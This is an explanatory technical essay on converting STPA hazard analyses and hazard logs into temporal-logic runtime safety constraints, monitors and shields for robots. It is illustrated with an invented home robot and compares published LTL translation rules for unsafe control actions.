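# Turning hazard analysis results into formal runtime safety constraints for robots

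## What a hazard analysis delivers and what a monitor can run

A hazard analysis is a structured study of how a system could hurt people or damage things, ideally done early enough to change the design. Nancy Leveson, in *An STPA Primer* (2013), describes it as "investigating an accident before it happens." Engineers have long done such studies on aircraft and chemical plants, and they now do them on robots that work close to people's bodies, as in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026). The results are mostly text, in tables of sentences such as "the arm moves while a person is too close", each listed with a reference number, a severity and a person's name.

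A runtime safety constraint is a rule that a program checks while the robot is working. The program can't check a sentence in ordinary language, so the rule must be a formula over quantities the robot can measure, and it must be true or false at every moment. Methods for checking such formulas are fairly mature. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), a paper on robots driven by language models, cites a long line of work on runtime checking, and also cites earlier researchers who named eliciting specifications as an important challenge. Mistakes in writing the formulas are also easy to miss. Petzold and von Hanxleden point out in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) that if somebody mistranslates or forgets a safety property, later verification may overlook flaws in the system.

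An invented home robot will serve as the example throughout. It drives around a flat, carries hot drinks to the person who lives there, and can switch the zones of a kitchen hob on and off. Nobody has built it, and its hazards, log entries and numbers are fictional too. Two sentences about it will come up again and again:

- UCA-1: The robot leaves the kitchen while a hob zone is on and unattended.
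- Log entry 7: The arm moves at working speed while a person is too close.

### From a loss to a constraint

UCA-1 takes the form of a result from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), Leveson's method for identifying when a controller's commands, or their absence, become dangerous. The analyst starts with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, and then identifies hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss under certain surrounding conditions. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions (UCAs), which are commands that lead to a hazard in a stated context. Inverting a UCA gives a constraint on the controller. Leveson and Thomas (2018) work through these steps for an airliner's automatic wheel brakes in their *STPA Handbook*, and the home robot example follows the same steps.

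| Link | Airliner brakes (shortened) | Home robot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Death or injury | Death or injury |
| Hazard | The aircraft decelerates after V1, the take-off decision speed | A hob zone is on with nobody attending it |
| UCA | The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off | The robot leaves the kitchen while a hob zone is on and unattended |
| Controller constraint | The autobrake must not brake during a normal take-off | The robot must not leave the kitchen while a hob zone is on and unattended |

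In the handbook, a well-formed UCA has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and a link back to the hazard. The four types of error are giving a command, withholding it, mistiming it and holding it for the wrong duration. The context matters most because commands such as braking or leaving a kitchen are unsafe only in some circumstances. Engineers would not include a command in the design if it were unsafe in every context.

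The constraint at the end of the chain already looks a little like logic. Thomas's lecture slides, *STPA Introduction* (2020), give two templates: the controller "shall provide" a command when one condition holds, and "shall not provide" it when another does. Substantial work remains before a monitor can run such a constraint.

The conditions themselves can lack the numbers a program needs to check them. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against using "unsafe" in a hazard because it makes the definition circular, yet one of their own example hazards is an aircraft that "comes too close" to other objects on the ground. Their timing constraint for the brakes requires braking "within TBD seconds" of touchdown. I don't think either is a lapse, since STPA works best before the design has settled, when nobody has the numbers yet.

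The handbook also requires the context of a UCA to describe the true state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. Thomas (2024), in a later *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thruster while the craft is in the air. The computer's mistaken belief about where the craft is explains the error but is not part of the UCA. This rule is right for the analysis, but a program on the robot has only sensor readings. In one of the handbook's brake scenarios, the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero during anti-skid operation, so the controller registers the aircraft as stopped and withholds the brakes. A safety program using the same signal would also register the aircraft as stopped and would raise no alarm.

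### Hazard logs and standards

Many projects keep their hazards in a hazard log, whatever method they used to find them. ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), guidance from the British Ministry of Defence, quotes the defence standard's definition of it as a "continually updated record" of hazards, accident sequences and accidents. Its suggested entry has a unique reference, a description of the functions or components and the states that make up the hazard, the severity of the related accident, a probability, the action taken to reduce the risk, and a cross-reference to the full analysis. The CAA's *Hazard Log Template*, from the British aviation regulator, is plainer. Filled in along its columns, entry 7 for the home robot might run as follows:

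- Hazard: the arm moves at working speed while a person is too close.
- Consequence: a blow from the arm, or a scald from the drink it holds.
- Existing mitigation: padding on the forearm.
- Current risk: severity 4 out of 5 (serious injury), likelihood not yet scored.
- Further mitigation: slow or stop the arm.
- Action by: the motion-control team, before the first home trial.

ASEMS's companion page, *Hazard Log*, adds a status field that shows, for example, whether an entry is new or awaiting confirmation of its mitigations. Staff close entries that no longer apply but never delete them, so a rule that cites an entry can still be traced to it years later.

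A log entry is less specific than a UCA. It describes a state, and its writer does not have to name a command or the controller that issues it. The remedy does not have to be software either, as ASEMS mentions training and user procedures alongside design changes.

Safety standards are the third source of rules. The new edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, covers inherently safe design, risk reduction measures and information for use (ISO, 2025). On the home robot, a gripper without sharp edges would be safe design, an automatic stop when someone touches the arm would be a risk reduction measure, and a manual page about hot liquids would be information for use. Only the automatic stop involves anything a program can compute. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, would fit the home robot more closely. In mid-2026, ISO listed its second edition as a final draft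 in the approval phase.

Even requirements about behaviour vary a good deal in how ready they are for a monitor to check. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) lists several from ISO robot standards and an earlier source. One limits joint speed to less than 0.25 rad/s, which a program can compare with an encoder reading without further work. Another forbids the robot to close its hand when the human is "too close", which leaves an engineer with about the same problem as log entry 7.

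### Traces, predicates and four operators

The monitor checks constraints against a trace, the sequence of sensed values and commands over time. A predicate is a true-or-false statement computed from those values, such as "distance to the nearest person is under 0.9 m". Here is a five-step trace of the home robot with four predicates evaluated.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
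| A hob zone is on | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| A person is in the kitchen | yes | no | no | no | no |
| The robot is in the kitchen | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The robot gets a command to leave | no | no | no | yes | no |

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how predicates hold over time. Its most common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), counts in steps and adds a handful of operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain that one judges an LTL formula from the first step of the trace, and that is how to read these:

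- Always, written G. "At every step, if a hob zone is on, the robot is in the kitchen." True here: the robot is present at steps 0 to 2, and from step 3 the condition no longer applies.
- Eventually, written F. "At some step, no hob zone is on." True, because of step 3.
- Next, written X. "At the next step, a person is in the kitchen." False, because the person has gone by step 1.
- Until, written U. "The robot is in the kitchen until no hob zone is on." True: the hob goes off at step 3, and the robot was there at every step before that.

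Under the usual definition of "until", the robot need not be in the kitchen at the step when the hob goes off. Petzold and von Hanxleden word the operator as "until and including", which would require the robot to be there for step 3 as well. Both readings give the same answer on this trace, but they would differ if the robot had left one step sooner.

Hazard-derived requirements often seem to concern reactions and the order of events. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes formalising 117 requirements for a robot that helps people dress, using a restricted English with fixed timing words. "Immediately" occurs in 44 of them and "before" in 38. The proportions may differ for other robots and teams, but expressing either word takes little more than the four operators above.

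Durations are more awkward in LTL. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) gives the example of an arm that may carry a heavy object for at most two minutes, to avoid overheating. If the robot samples its sensors ten times a second, an LTL formula has to express that limit as 1,200 steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) works on real time and real-valued signals, so a formula can include "within 120 seconds" and "under 0.9 m" directly. STL can also give a margin, which measures how far the trace is from breaking the rule. The ward robot in *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) uses this margin to rank its alerts by severity.

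### Safety, liveness, monitors and shields

"The robot never leaves the kitchen while a hob zone is on" is a safety property because any violation is evident at some finite moment and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo it. Alshiekh and colleagues define this formally by requiring that every trace that violates the specification has a beginning after which no continuation could satisfy it. A safety property may also involve time, as in their example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

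"The robot eventually switches the hob off" is a liveness property. Even after an hour with the hob on, the robot might still switch it off, so no finite trace can refute the statement and a monitor can never detect a violation. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because a monitor can check at the deadline whether the robot has switched the hob off. The hospital-ward system likewise requires a medicine's expected physiological effect to occur between a lower and an upper time limit after the patient takes the dose.

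Safety properties alone are not enough, because a robot that never moves satisfies both of the home robot's sentences. Petzold and von Hanxleden therefore extend STPA with "Desired Control Actions", so the resulting model also covers what the system should do.

A monitor is a component that observes the trace and reports a violation, or an approaching one. A shield goes further and blocks or replaces commands so that the specification is never violated, given its model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield in one of two positions. It can sit before the learning agent and hand it a list of safe actions at each decision, or sit after the agent and correct an action only when that action is unsafe. Their example of a car heading for a cliff shows why the model matters. By the time a program can detect the fall, braking is useless, so the shield has to slow the car well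 before the edge, and for that it needs at least a coarse description of how cars move. (Engineers compute the shield in advance, by solving a game between the system and its environment.)

### The two sentences as formulas

For a UCA in which giving the command is the error, Petzold and von Hanxleden adopt a formula from earlier work by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues: always, if the context holds, the controller does not send the command. When analysts have set out the contexts as a table of variable values, software can generate such formulas automatically. UCA-1 fits the pattern directly:

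`G( (zone_on ∧ unattended) → ¬leave_kitchen )`

Read aloud, this is "at every step, if a hob zone is on and unattended, the robot gets no command to leave the kitchen". Log entry 7 comes out almost the same, although it restricts a movement where UCA-1 restricts a command:

`G( person_too_close → ¬arm_at_working_speed )`

Both sentences are safety properties, and a monitor for either takes a few lines of code. The only remaining difficulty is defining what the names in them refer to.

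Whether the monitor catches a violation can depend on how `unattended` is defined. Suppose the hob in the trace above stays on to the end. The person leaves after step 0, the robot gets its command to leave at step 3, and by step 4 the kitchen is empty with the hob still on. If "unattended" means that no person is in the kitchen, the context holds at step 3, the command violates the formula, and the monitor reports it. But an engineer could reasonably decide that a robot able to switch off the hob counts as attending it. The hob is then attended at step 3, because the robot is still in the kitchen, so the command is allowed. At step 4 the hob is unattended, but the robot has already left and there is no longer a command to leave. The formula is therefore true at all five steps, even though UCA-1 was meant to rule out this trace.

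The other names in that formula are only slightly better defined. `zone_on` could come from the position of the knob or the temperature of the plate, which give different answers for some minutes after someone turns the knob to zero. With several zones, the formula also has to pair each zone with its own attendance. Otherwise, a person stirring a pot on one zone will count as attending to a forgotten pan on another. `leave_kitchen` might mean that the robot has a navigation goal outside the room or that its base is crossing the threshold.

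In the second formula, `person_too_close` needs a threshold distance and a choice of points to measure between: the person's hand or torso, and the gripper or the cup. `arm_at_working_speed` needs a limit, and 0.25 rad/s at the shoulder moves the hand of a long arm faster than that of a short one. If the camera loses the person and the software treats "no person found" as "no person near", `person_too_close` turns false and the formula lets the arm run at full speed even though the person may still be beside it. Nothing in the wording of log entry 7 suggests a requirement for this case. The dressing robot in *Plenty to FRET About* has a separate one, which stops all motion immediately when user tracking is lost.

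## Deciding which hazards a runtime constraint can prevent

UCA-1 and log entry 7 went into formulas without much trouble, which makes it tempting to translate every other line of the hazard analysis the same way. Some lines would not repay the work. A formula can describe a cup of tea on its way to the floor perfectly well, but the robot can do nothing about it by then. It saves effort to sort the entries before writing any formulas, by asking four questions of each:

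- Does every violation show at some finite moment?
- Can the robot sense the context?
- Does an intervention exist, meaning an action the safety component can take itself, such as braking or locking the arm?
- Does the intervention have time to work?

When a hazard seems impossible to prevent with a runtime constraint, the engineer can sometimes make one work by rewording the hazard analysis entry, adding a sensor, or writing the constraint for an earlier point in the chain of events. If none of these helps, the hazard remains, and someone other than the person writing the formulas has to deal with it.

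### What stopping the robot can enforce

Most of the theory about which rules one program can enforce on another comes from computer security. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* covers mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and many operating-system checks work this way. Such a mechanism must accept or reject each execution on its own, without comparing it to other possible executions. It can't rely on what the program will do later, and it must reject a bad execution after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any policy such a mechanism can enforce is a safety property.

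One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The enforcing automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. UCA-1 has much the same structure, with "a zone is on and unattended" in place of "file read" and the command to leave in place of sending. The difference is that the robot can return to the harmless state by switching the zone off.

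The converse does not hold, because some safety properties cannot be enforced by any mechanism that can only halt its target. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Like other deadlines, it is a safety property, but terminating the program doesn't enforce it, since "the passage of time cannot be stopped." If the limit is in program steps instead of seconds, halting does enforce it, because a halted program takes no steps. Halting cannot enforce "the robot switches the hob off within ten minutes", because a halted robot will miss the deadline.

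*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, makes the difference precise by dividing events into those the mechanism can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. The mechanism can enforce a policy that forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure, because it can refuse them until enough ticks have passed. It cannot enforce a policy that requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the trace is still legal and the mechanism must allow it, but it cannot prevent the fourth tick, which violates the policy.

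We can therefore test a hazard entry by identifying which event completes the violation. For UCA-1, it is the command to leave, which the safety component can refuse. For log entry 7, it may be the arm speeding up, which the component can also prevent, or the person stepping closer, which it can't, so a rule for this entry has to slow the arm before the person gets too close.

The hazard behind UCA-1 is harder to prevent than UCA-1 itself. A hob zone can be left on and unattended when the person walks out of the kitchen while the robot is in the living room. The robot has given no unsafe command, so a runtime constraint has no command to block.

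### Suppressing a command and inserting one

A monitor can enforce more properties if it can do more than halt its target. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker compare two models. A truncation automaton either accepts the program's next action or halts the program. An edit automaton can suppress an action or insert one that the program did not request. To enforce a property, either automaton must always produce output that obeys it and must preserve the meaning of any execution that already obeyed it. Under these requirements, truncation automata are essentially limited to safety properties, while edit automata can also enforce some liveness properties.

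The monitor reports to the program that its actions have gone through, but holds them back until the whole sequence has turned out to be legal, then releases them. For example, a policy might require any program that does anything to eventually run an audit. The monitor withholds every action until the audit comes. If the audit never comes, the program has had no outside effect, which the policy allows.

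Very little of this applies to robots. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't withhold an email and report it as sent if the program needs the reply, and that delaying an action may change its effect if the effect depends on timing. Most of a robot's wheel and arm movements are like the email. The navigation software can't plan the next move until the wheels have turned, and a robot can't undo pouring a cup of coffee.

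The distinction between suppressing and inserting also applies here, and it fits the four types of error in STPA well. The safety component suppresses a command that should not be given and inserts a required command that the robot withholds. It delays a command that comes too early, and if a command would come too late, it inserts the command before the deadline. It inserts a stop when the robot holds a command for too long, and suppresses the ending when the robot would end a command too soon.

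Inserting an action usually requires more from the hardware than suppressing one. The component only has to sit between the planner and the wheels to suppress `leave_kitchen`. It needs its own working connection to the hob to switch it off, and that connection has to survive whatever stopped the planner from doing so. Ligatti and colleagues mention a software version of this problem, in which a monitor can't insert an action because it lacks a secret key.

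Suppression is hard to make complete. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that the rule holds only if the predicate for sending covers them all. The home robot might leave the kitchen because it is following a navigation goal, a carer is steering it with a joystick, or a low battery has started the docking routine. A visitor might also push it through the door, which a filter on commands cannot prevent.

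### Facts of the world and variables the robot can sense

A hazard analysis entry may describe an enforceable rule and still depend on something the robot cannot know. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) separates the requirement, which describes how the world should be, from the specification, which describes what the machine does at its boundary with the world. In its example of a zoo turnstile, the customer wants the number of entries never to exceed the number of payments. The computer can lock and unlock the barrier, and it gets a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when someone enters the zoo.

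The customer's sentence is therefore a requirement but not yet a specification. Jackson and Zave require a specification to mention only phenomena the machine shares with the world, constrain only events the machine controls, and state its conditions only in terms of the past. The computer doesn't control coin events, since it can detect coins but can't make anyone pay. The specification can instead rely on facts about the turnstile that are true whatever the software does. Nobody can enter without pushing the barrier first, and a locked barrier doesn't move. So the software can count pushes instead of entries and lock the barrier when the number of pushes reaches the number of coins.

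Much depends on those background facts, and they can be wrong. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023) combines STPA with this way of thinking for a car whose doors should be locked exactly when it is moving. The controller can't sense movement directly, so it receives pulses from the wheels, and the designers assume that the wheels turn exactly when the car moves. Given that assumption, and two more that the pulse and lock signals work, a short proof shows that the doors behave correctly.

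Innes and colleagues then drop the assumption about the wheels and look for a situation in which it fails. They find one in a driving simulator, where the road's friction falls from 1.0 to 0.5 or less while the car is moving, and the car skids. The wheels stop turning, so the pulses stop, and the controller unlocks the doors while the car is still moving. The work is a proof of concept, and the researchers matched the logical terms to the simulator's parameters by hand. Still, it suggests that anyone sorting a hazard log could adopt the easy habit of writing, next to each sensed variable, the assumption that links it to the physical state it is meant to measure.

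Suppose the home robot reads `zone_on` from a current sensor on the hob's supply. This assumes that current flows whenever a zone is on. Many electric hobs hold a low setting by switching the heating element on and off, so the current can drop to zero for some seconds while the zone is still on. A rule based only on the sensor reading would let the robot leave during that time. Treating the zone as on until the current has been off for a couple of minutes would fix this, but the robot would have to wait. The entry passes, with the assumption recorded. Words about people, such as "unattended", are much harder to tie to a sensor.

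### Whether there is time, and where to put the monitor

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) describes a monitor that gives one of three verdicts on the trace so far: the property will hold whatever happens next, it is violated whatever happens next, or either outcome is still possible. In a physical system, the monitor can report a violation too late to prevent it, as it would for a car heading for a cliff.

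Their remedy adds a backup controller and a set of states from which that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. At every step, software simulates the inputs the main controller proposes. If these lead back into the safe set within a fixed number of steps without a violation, the system applies the first input and stores the rest. If they don't, it applies the inputs stored at the last successful check, then switches permanently to the backup controller. Abate and colleagues prove that this keeps a deterministic system safe if the model is correct and a safe set exists.

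A runtime constraint can prevent a hazard only if a backup action still works once the robot can recognise the danger. A cup that slides off a tray 0.9 m above the floor lands about 0.43 seconds later. The arm can't catch it in that time, so a constraint triggered by a falling cup acts too late. A constraint on the tray's tilt and acceleration acts earlier, when a backup action may well still work. The backup action can also create a new hazard, for example if the robot brakes hard to avoid hitting a person and throws hot tea over them.

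The time available to respond to a hazard depends partly on which part of the system the monitor observes. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) counts detection as "in-time" if it comes before the accident and leaves time to respond. The paper uses the last step of STPA, which identifies possible causes of each unsafe control action, to decide where monitors should go. Data monitors check inputs from sensors and other controllers. Network monitors check for delays and faulty messages. Functional monitors check whether a controller responds correctly to its inputs.

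Gautham and colleagues used a simulated car with automatic emergency braking as their test case. When the braking controller applies the brakes, it also sends a status signal so that the speed controller releases the throttle. They injected a fault into that signal, and the car braked and accelerated at the same time. Four seconds into the simulation, it was 1.9 m from the object ahead, closer than the 2.4 m minimum for safe operation. A functional monitor on the braking controller, which checks that strong deceleration comes with a non-zero status, reported the fault well before then. The functional monitor on the speed controller did not report it, because that controller was responding properly to the wrong status. The network monitor did not report it either, because the messages were arriving normally.

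In a second simulation, an attacker sent messages on the car's internal network that delayed the distance and speed data going to the braking controller. The network monitor detected the delay. A functional monitor, which checks that the car is slowing down once the time to collision is shorter than the stopping time, also raised an alarm, but much later.

The case for monitors close to the cause is convincing, but both faults came from loss scenarios that the monitors had been written for, so the simulations can't show how the scheme handles a cause the analysts missed. A monitor on the distance itself would react to any cause, but only once the distance was too short. It seems sensible to keep both kinds. For log entry 7, in addition to the rule about distance and speed, the home robot could check the age of the last measurement of the person, the delay between the camera and the arm controller,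 and whether the commanded speed drops as the distance does.

### Where the rejected entries go

ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment and risk reduction, ranks the kinds of measure that ISO 10218-1 covers: inherently safe design first, then safeguarding and complementary protective measures, then information for use. Training is mostly up to the people who run the machine, who depend on information from the manufacturer.

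A hazard that a runtime constraint cannot prevent should go to the designers before anyone adds a warning to the manual. A lid on a cup still works when the software has crashed, but a warning works only if someone has read it and remembers it. The hazard log should record who took on each of these hazards.

Design changes also come before safeguards for the entries that pass. A shield that stops the arm near a person acts as a safeguard, so the first question is whether the arm could be light and slow enough not to need stopping. A hob that switches itself off when nobody has touched it for ten minutes would remove much of the need for the UCA-1 constraint, and would also work on evenings when the robot is on its charger.

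### From STPA to rules for a calendar agent

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) sort hazards this way for a software agent, driven by a large language model, that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. In their example, the user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room and emails the user's colleagues the reason.

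An adapted STPA produces two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential event details, with nothing private unless the user authorises it. The agent must also promptly notify the other attendees whenever it updates an event. Doshi and colleagues turn the privacy requirement into an information-flow rule that no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Event details are private from anyone who isn't attending, and anything derived from them is at least as private. The researchers turn the notification requirement into a temporal rule that one email to every attendee must directly follow each update.

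They then sort the resulting constraints into four tiers:

- A blocklist denies a flow outright, such as private data going into an email.
- A mustlist demands one, such as the emails after an update.
- An allowlist lets safe flows through without asking, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- Confirmation puts the doubtful or high-stakes cases to the user, such as an email that would include private information.

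Schneider points out that information flow is not a property of single executions, because whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other runs. A monitor can therefore only enforce a stricter rule that excludes the flow. Doshi and colleagues' most conservative option, forbidding any email after the agent has listed events, is nearly identical to Schneider's rule about files and messages. Taken literally, this option would also conflict with the mustlist, since an agent that had read the calendar could no longer send the emails that each update requires.

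Enforcing the mustlist requires insertion. Doshi and colleagues envisage software that intercepts each tool call before it runs. That software could refuse every other call until the emails have gone out, but if the agent stops after the update, there is no call to refuse and nobody gets an email. To guarantee that the emails go out, the software would have to send them itself. Also, "promptly" has become "directly followed by", which fixes the order of the calls but sets no time limit.

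This rule has a sensing problem too, even though it uses no sensors. Whether data is private depends on facts about people's lives that the rule can't observe, so it can only check a label. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring tools to declare their capabilities, the confidentiality of their data and how far their output can be trusted. A tool can also declare "unsure", which triggers a confirmation.

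The evidence so far comes from a model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, and not from a deployed agent. Alloy's analyser searches all traces up to a bounded size. It quickly found leaks without the policies and found none once they were added. The policies still allowed useful traces in which the agent reschedules an event and notifies people. The result holds for the modelled tools and for traces within that bound, provided the labels are correct. The software to intercept real tool calls is left to future work.

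### Six entries for the home robot

The table applies the four questions to UCA-1, log entry 7 and four more invented entries.

| Entry | Violation shows at a finite moment? | Can the robot sense the context? | Intervention | Time to work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1: The robot leaves the kitchen while a hob zone is on and unattended | Yes | Yes, from hob current and person detection | Refuse the command | Yes | Runtime rule |
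| UCA-2: The robot does not switch off an unattended hob zone | Only with a deadline | Yes, as for UCA-1 | Switch the zone off by radio | Yes, several minutes | Runtime rule, once reworded |
| Log entry 7: The arm moves at working speed while a person is too close | Yes | Yes, while tracking works | Slow or stop the arm | Only if it starts early | Runtime rule with a margin |
| Log entry 8: A hot drink slides off the tray | Yes | Yes, from tray tilt and weight | None once the cup is sliding | No | Recessed cup holder, plus a rule on tilt and acceleration |
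| Log entry 9: The robot lets go of a hot drink that the person can't hold | Yes | No | Keep hold of the cup | Yes, before release | Lidded cup with two handles; advice to carers |
| Log entry 10: Someone touches a zone that is off but still hot | Yes | Partly: plate temperature, but not always the hand | None that cools the plate | No | Hob with a cooler surface, or a guard; warning light and manual |

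People are most likely to disagree about log entry 9, which concerns whether the person is holding the cup. An engineer could write a valid formula that lets the gripper release the cup only when it senses a pull, but this wouldn't ensure that the person is holding it, because someone with weak hands can pull at a cup and still drop it.

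## Turning unsafe control actions into temporal logic

UCA-1 fits the simplest pattern, a command that must not be given in a certain context. Other UCAs concern a command that is never given, is given at the wrong time or lasts too long, and formulas for these are much easier to get wrong. *Generating Formal Model-Based Safety Requirements for Complex, Software- and Human-Intensive Systems* (Thomas and Leveson, 2012) gave STPA a formal structure from which engineers can generate requirements. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) developed this structure into a table-based procedure. Two pairs of researchers have since written rules for translating the results into LTL, but they disagree about most of the rules, and neither pair wrote for a robot that has to decide before it has seen the next step.

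### UCA-1 in four steps

The translation starts by splitting the unsafe control action into parts. Thomas, in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, uses four of the handbook's five parts, leaving out the link to the hazard, and has only two types, "provided" and "not provided". For UCA-1, the controller is the robot's task planner, the type is "provided", the command is `leave_kitchen` and the context is "a hob zone is on and unattended". Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, leave out the controller as well, because they handle controllers one at a time, and add the timing, which can be "any time" (as in UCA-1), "too early" or "too late".

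Next, the analyst breaks the context into process-model variables, which are the quantities a controller keeps track of in order to choose its commands, and lists the values each can take. Thomas's example is a controller for train doors. It tracks the train's motion, the train's position, whether there is an emergency, whether someone is in the doorway, and how far the door is open. Each variable has "unknown" among its values. The last one has four values and the others have three, which makes 324 combinations. UCA-1 needs only two variables for each hob zone:

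- Zone: off, on or unknown.
- Attendance: attended, unattended or unknown.

The third step is the context table. Each row is a combination of values, and the analyst decides whether giving the command under those values would lead to a hazard. An entry of "doesn't matter" merges rows that have the same answer, which is how Thomas reduces the table for opening the train doors to five rows. Opening them is hazardous in both rows where the train is moving, and also when the train has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency. Software can fill in some of the entries. For a valve in a nuclear power plant, three rules from the analysts are enough to complete a table of 16 rows.

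Here is the table for `leave_kitchen` and one hob zone, with nine combinations in seven rows.

| Row | Zone | Attendance | Is it hazardous to give the command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Doesn't matter | No |
| 2 | On | Attended | No |
| 3 | On | Unattended | Yes |
| 4 | On | Unknown | Treat as yes |
| 5 | Unknown | Attended | No |
| 6 | Unknown | Unattended | Treat as yes |
| 7 | Unknown | Unknown | Treat as yes |

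Thomas lists "unknown" as a possible value, but no row in his completed door tables uses it. A hazard analysis can omit that value because its contexts describe the true state of the world, but a monitor's table needs rows for when sensors fail.

Thomas also has analysts fill in a second table, for withholding the command. Withholding `leave_kitchen` is not hazardous in any of these seven rows, but it might be if the analysts added a variable for someone calling for help from another room. If giving and withholding the command are both hazardous in the same row, the analysts must resolve the conflict before the rules go into a shield.

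The last step writes one formula for each hazardous row:

```
Row 3:  G( (zone = on ∧ attendance = unattended) → ¬leave_kitchen )
Row 4:  G( (zone = on ∧ attendance = unknown) → ¬leave_kitchen )
Row 6:  G( (zone = unknown ∧ attendance = unattended) → ¬leave_kitchen )
Row 7:  G( (zone = unknown ∧ attendance = unknown) → ¬leave_kitchen )
```

Together they are equivalent to a single formula:

`G( (zone ≠ off ∧ attendance ≠ attended) → ¬leave_kitchen )`

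Under the combined formula, the robot gets no command to leave unless it can confirm that the zone is off or that somebody is attending to it. A direct translation of UCA-1 gives only the formula for row 3. If the current sensor fails while a pan is on the hob and the kitchen is empty, the row 3 formula lets the robot leave, but the combined formula keeps it there. The drawback is that a broken sensor can keep the robot in the kitchen until somebody comes in.

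Errors can occur even with this simple pattern. In Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's train-door example, the written requirement forbids the command to close the door when the train has stopped at the platform, the door is open and a person is in the doorway. But the printed formula gives the door's state as closed. A monitor running that formula would not flag a command that closes the door on someone, because the door is still open when the command is given.

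### Two sets of rules

From here on, `c` means that the context holds and `a` means that the controller sends the command. For UCAs of the type "provided", `c` marks the time when the command is dangerous. For all the other types, it marks the time when the command should be sent, so a command "applied too long" becomes dangerous once `c` has ended.

In the traces in the tables below, C marks a step where only the context holds, A marks a step where the controller sends the command outside the context, CA marks a step with both, and a dash marks a step with neither. After the last step shown, nothing more happens.

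Abdulkhaleq and Wagner give rules for four types.

| Type | Formula | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | `G( c → ¬a )` | `–, C, –` | `–, CA, –` |
| Not provided | `G( c → X a )` | `–, C, A, –` | `–, CA, –` |
| Too early | `G( (a → c) ∧ ¬(a U c) )` | `–, –, –` | `–, CA, –` |
| Too late | `G( (c → a) ∧ ¬(c U a) )` | `–, –, –` | `–, CA, –` |

The rule for "provided" works as intended. In the other three rows, a trace violates the rule when the controller sends the command exactly while the context holds, and such a command is hard to call missing or mistimed.

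Petzold and von Hanxleden keep the rule for "provided", replace the other three, and add rules for the two types that concern duration. In their rule for "not provided", `r` is short for `(a R c) ∧ F a`. The operator R, "release", requires the context to last at least through the step at which the command comes.

| Type | Formula | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | `G( c → ¬a )` | `–, A, C, –` | `–, C, CA, –` |
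| Not provided | `(c → r) ∧ G( (¬c ∧ X c) → X r )` | `–, C, CA, –` | `–, C, C, –` |
| Too late | `(c → a) ∧ G( ¬c → X(c → a) )` | `–, CA, C, –` | `–, C, CA, –` |
| Too early | `G( (¬c ∧ X c) → ¬a )` | `–, CA, –` | `–, A, CA, –` |
| Applied too long | `G( (c ∧ a) → X(¬c → ¬a) )` | `–, CA, CA, –` | `–, CA, A, –` |
| Stopped too soon | `G( (c ∧ a) → X(¬a → ¬c) )` | `–, CA, CA, –` | `–, CA, C, –` |

The part `¬c ∧ X c` holds only at the last step before the context begins. The rules for "not provided" and "too late" each start with an extra clause to cover traces that are already in the context at the first step.

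Petzold and von Hanxleden argue against the older timing rules by showing harmless traces that those rules reject. The standard definition of "until" leads to a more general result, that the older "too late" rule allows only traces in which neither the context nor the command ever occurs. Under that definition, `c U a` is true at any step where the command `a` is true, whether or not the context `c` holds. The rule forbids `c U a` at every step, so it forbids the command altogether. It also requires the command whenever the context holds, so the context can never hold either. The same reasoning applies to the "too early" rule with `c` and `a` swapped.

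The objection also holds under Petzold and von Hanxleden's unusual definition of "until" as "until and including". With that definition, the older "too late" rule accepts exactly the traces in which the context never arises, and the older "too early" rule accepts exactly those in which the command never comes, so neither rule is useful to an engineer.

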